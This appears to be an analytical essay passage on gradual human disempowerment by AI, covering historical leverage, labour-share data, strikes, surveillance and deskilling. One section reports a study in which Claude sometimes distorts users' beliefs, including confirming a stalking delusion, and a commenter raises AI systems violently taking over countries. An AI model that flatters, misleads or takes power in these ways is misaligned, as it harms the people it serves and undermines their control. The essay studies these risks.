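People who can't threaten to withhold taxes or labor can still threaten disorder. Historians have long argued about whether fear of revolution persuaded Britain's elite to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this using the Swing riots, which farm laborers staged between the elections of 1830 and 1831. For each of 244 English constituencies, they compared the number of riots within 10 km with the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831. Voters who had experienced violence nearby turned toward reform.

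Only 344,000 people could vote for that Parliament, so the riots worked by frightening a small electorate. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied instead the members of Parliament who voted on the reform bill in March 1831, shortly before that year's election. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important in their decisions. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not.

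The farm laborers' example is somewhat encouraging, because they could still frighten voters even as machines were taking over their winter work. But the Act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men, and most farm laborers had to wait until 1884. The laborers also faced a state with few professional police outside London. When the reformers later expanded policing in the towns, they needed recruits for the new forces and taxes that elected representatives had to approve. A government with automated police and revenue from AI companies might need neither.

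### Landowners and kings

Elites can lose influence too. Duvenaud's example of the English landowners who missed out on industrial wealth also appears in a 2025 post by Beren Millidge. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit cites the post to argue that owning a share of everything is hard while technology is changing what is worth owning.

The landowners' political power didn't prevent their decline either. They still dominated Parliament in 1846, when it repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had propped up the price of their grain. Many of them sat in the House of Lords, which could veto most legislation until 1911, but they never regained their old position. Their decline was slow, though, and mostly relative. Families whose land held coal or lay in the path of London's growth did very well. Much of the danger came from owning one kind of asset, so people with diversified savings would be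 less exposed if they could buy into the new companies.

The dispute over British kings is about how they lost power. Kulveit describes the loss as quiet drift. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he gives the example of the tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from officials who collected customs in the 13th century, when kings had a real say over customs and could spend the money.

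Another commenter answers that kings lost power mainly through force or the threat of it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne after defying it. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the execution of Louis XVI in France showed later British kings what could happen if they resisted. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering peacefully, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover. A third commenter adds that medieval kings were never as powerful as they looked. The nobles kept them because a royal court was useful for settling disputes, and they could remove a king who became too unpopular.

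The English monarchy lost power more through force than drift in the 17th century, but much of its later decline was gradual. No monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, although no law abolished the power to do so. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for an annual payment from Parliament, which kept the royal family comfortable but made it more dependent on Parliament. The monarchy had recovered once, in 1660, when Charles II took the throne eleven years after his father's execution because enough powerful people wanted a king again, including the general whose army controlled London. Later kings had no comparable group of allies who needed them to rule.

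### Influence without economic leverage

Some groups have had influence, or won better treatment, even though they could put little economic pressure on anyone. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. Under Britain's "triple lock", the government promises to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Such cases are a good objection to the idea that governments look after people only while they are useful.

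But pensioners vote under the same rules as workers, and most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. A government that took the vote away from everyone over 70 would also have to deal with their children, who staff its offices and army. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers to back them up.

Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed is false as a general rule, as slavery shows. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and still treated them brutally. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, and owners used violence to prevent that.

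The end of slavery in most British colonies depended on both resistance by enslaved people and support from allies in Britain. Enslaved people had no vote, but large numbers of British people petitioned for abolition, and some boycotted sugar from slave plantations. In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and the strike became a revolt. Parliament passed the abolition law in 1833, after the first election under the Reform Act. The law provided £20 million in compensation to slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved.

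Many of the allies had influence as voters, taxpayers and customers, so this success also depended partly on people whom the government needed. But many abolitionists acted from moral conviction and had nothing to gain, which is harder to fit into Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People with power do sometimes share it with people they don't need. After full automation, such help would have to come from whoever still had influence, perhaps a small group of owners and officials, or from AI systems that cared about people's interests.

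### No ruler has been able to do without people

All the rulers in these cases, including those with oil, needed human workers, soldiers and officials. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In late 1978 the oil workers, a very small part of the labor force, went on strike and cut exports to almost nothing. The following February the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. The revolution didn't produce a democracy, but it showed that even a well-armed oil state could fall when a few essential workers and enough soldiers stopped cooperating.

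Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that even the worst governments of the past relied on people, so people kept some influence over them, and these governments eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Oil states are evidence of what can happen when rulers need fewer people, but there is no record of a ruler who needed none. Popular influence might shrink steadily as the need for people falls, or it might hold up fairly well until no workers or soldiers are indispensable. In the second case, evidence from oil states would make the danger look smaller than it is, because they all still needed some workers and soldiers. The evidence could also make the danger look larger than it is, because most oil autocracies never had strong democratic institutions, and law and habit might protect people for longer in countries that have them.

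## What is observed now: are the levers weakening?

If people's influence shrinks steadily, data on pay, hiring, protest and skill should already show some of the loss. But if it collapses only late in the process, the same data could look reassuring for a long time.

### Pay and hiring

Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the US labor share has stayed near 60% for a century is out of date. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that it stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The latest official figure is 52.8%, the lowest on record, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000 and says the Bureau's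 records go back to 1947.

The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming. Workers' share is lower still across the whole economy, where employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits between July and September, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) report a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They credit the Bureau, but their chart uses an international dataset, the Penn World Table, so 67.8% and 52.8% should not be read as part of the same trend.

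By the simple strike formula given earlier, a walkout by half the workforce would have cut business output by about 32% in 2000 and would cut it by about 26% now. Both losses are too large for any government to ignore. At the average pace since 2000, labor's share of output would take about 113 years to fall to 5%, where such a strike would do little damage. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, when the share fell 0.9 points in three months, it would take about 13 years. One quarter is a poor basis for a forecast, and the Bureau revises these figures. The 52.9% that Nordqvist (2026) reported in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* is a first estimate. Still, the slow long-run trend gives little assurance if AI makes the decline much faster.

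AI can't explain most of the fall so far, because the fall began two decades before chatbots. Autor and Kausik list the main suspected causes as technology in general, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. If weaker unions contributed, the share fell partly because workers had already lost bargaining power.

A falling labor share doesn't have to mean lower pay. The average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour, so if the share fell from 60% to 50% while output per hour rose by half, wages would rise by 25%. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounts for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In their model, each further 1% fall in the share (roughly half a percentage point) would raise average wages by about 2.4%. This assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik expect wages to suffer if companies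 are keeping more of their income because they face fewer competitors. They also warn that democracy could be strained if workers own little of the capital. If wages rise while the share falls, workers would be disempowered in relative terms, but they might not mind much.

Hiring data fit the timing of AI better. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists AI as a possible cause. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued. Many companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would have slowed office hiring even without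 AI.

The gap comes from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off, which could make resistance much harder. Laid-off workers know what they have lost, and they often have former colleagues or a union to organize with. Graduates whose applications go unanswered may never learn whether AI was the reason, and they can't strike against a company that never employed them.

### Strikes over AI

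Workers who already have jobs have won some protection. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, struck against video game companies for almost eleven months, largely over AI, before suspending the strike in June 2025. The contract its members ratified that July requires companies to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so that companies can't weaken the strike by using the replicas to generate new material. But a right of consent doesn't let performers stop companies from using synthetic voices that aren't copied from anyone in particular.

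Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts had more leverage. About 45,000 of them closed the ports for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raised wages by 62% and kept out fully automated equipment. They are a tiny fraction of the American workforce, but nobody else could unload the ships. Their success supports the earlier point that a small group doing essential work can have far more power than its pay suggests. Workers whose employers could manage without them for a month don't have this leverage, and the dockworkers' contract expires in 2030.

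Many workers might also voluntarily give up the power to strike by leaving their jobs in return for a guaranteed income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India about how much guaranteed income, as a percentage of their current pay, would persuade them to quit. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. A slight majority of workers said they would quit for 80%, and about three quarters for 100%. A fifth would refuse even 120%. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them tended to accept less.

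These answers are hypothetical, and Jacobs stresses that people may overstate or understate what they would do. Still, the answers suggest that a generous basic income could lead most people to willingly give up their ability to strike. Recipients might use their time for politics, but surveyed workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay mostly planned on leisure and travel.

### Whose judgment?

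Loss of influence could also begin in people's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, and the other two are listed as affiliated with Anthropic, so the study is not an independent test of the theory or the product.

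The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead this person about what lives in the forest, pressure them into adopting priorities that aren't their own, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

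A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's view of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is Claude confirming someone's belief that a network of agents is stalking them. The other two kinds, in which users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions, were each rated severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

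When the authors included moderate cases, the rates were about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for society and culture, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Signs of harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The authors consider these figures lower bounds because users don't always return to the chatbot to report what went wrong.

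The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincides with the release of new Claude models, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

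Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Ratings were well below average where someone had acted and regretted it, as expected, since regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But ratings were still above average where someone had apparently adopted a false belief. People who have been misled often don't know it, so customer feedback alone is unlikely to correct this problem, and a company that trains its models on such ratings could make it worse.

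None of this measures whether companies, governments or the media respond less to people. Someone could be fully empowered by the study's definition and still have no say in how their country is run. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this when they separate situational empowerment from living in a world that matches one's values. They also suggest that teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, and that this work would then fill institutions. Conversations from one company's chatbot can't test that hypothesis. The study is better evidence about cultural pressure, which depends on people noticing that something is wrong and forming their own view of it.

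### Protest under surveillance

Some of the best evidence that AI can weaken protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition technology. Protests are more likely in some kinds of weather, so the researchers used weather to estimate whether the technology reduced unrest. In places that had already bought more of it, the same weather led to less unrest.

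The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the government. Protest thus led to purchases that made later protest harder and helped the industry that supplied the tools. This is a small, documented case of the mutual reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The estimate of how well surveillance worked is indirect, though, because places that buy facial recognition may also tighten control in other ways.

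Surveillance did not prevent nationwide protests in November 2022 in China, one of the most heavily monitored countries in the world. After a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, crowds in many cities demonstrated against strict COVID controls, and the government dropped most of those controls within weeks. The protests may have contributed to that change, but they were probably not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading widely and the controls were hurting the economy. The police later found and detained some of the participants.

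Human officers still made the arrests in both periods. Facial recognition helps a government find protesters, but it doesn't remove the need for police who are willing to detain them. The evidence from China is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if machines made the arrests too.

### Skills after AI arrives

The enrichment paradox model simulated how people lose skills when they delegate to AI, while Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied real doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still did some exams without it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of exams in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of their unaided exams in the three months after.

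The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of about a fifth in their detection rate is worrying. They also still got plenty of practice in the second period, when they did 648 of their 1,382 exams without AI. If the AI caused the decline, requiring people to do some of the work themselves may protect their skills less than one would hope.

But it's also plausible that the doctors were more tired or rushed in the second period, when they did 1,382 exams, up from 795 in the first. The study can't rule this out because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. It also didn't test recovery, which would have required taking the AI away again to see whether, and how quickly, the detection rate returned to 28%.

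### Opposition, and opposition that changes something

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. This is evidence, at least for now, against a future in which people lose influence and hardly anyone sees a problem. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and the result doesn't show what people would give up to slow AI down.

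Jedlička expects people who lose work to AI to form a resistance, and Jacobs finds partial support for this. In all four countries, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry took a more negative view of its effect on politics. In the UK, the only country where he asked, they were also more likely to believe that the political and economic system is rigged. But people who expected AI to replace them personally took a somewhat more favorable view of its political effects, and this expectation had no clear link to believing the system is rigged or to voting for right-wing or populist parties.

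One reason is that many people who expected to be replaced still thought AI would be good for jobs in their industry. This was true of roughly half of those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status, but only 23% of those who valued it mainly for the pay. The survey can't show what causes what, and people who already distrust politics may expect worse from AI. It also measures fears about the future, and workers who have lost their jobs might react more strongly.

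Some opposition has changed outcomes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data center after residents complained about the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits.

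Like the actors and dockworkers, these opponents were trying to stop or limit something new. Reversing disempowerment would require removing AI from work that already depends on it, which they didn't have to do. Their victories show that votes and strikes are still effective, but they are weaker evidence that people could undo a change after votes and strikes had become less effective.

Investors also seem to think elections matter. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. They were also worried about financing and returns on AI spending, so the election explains only part of the sell-off in tech stocks. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027 and could still leave construction alone.
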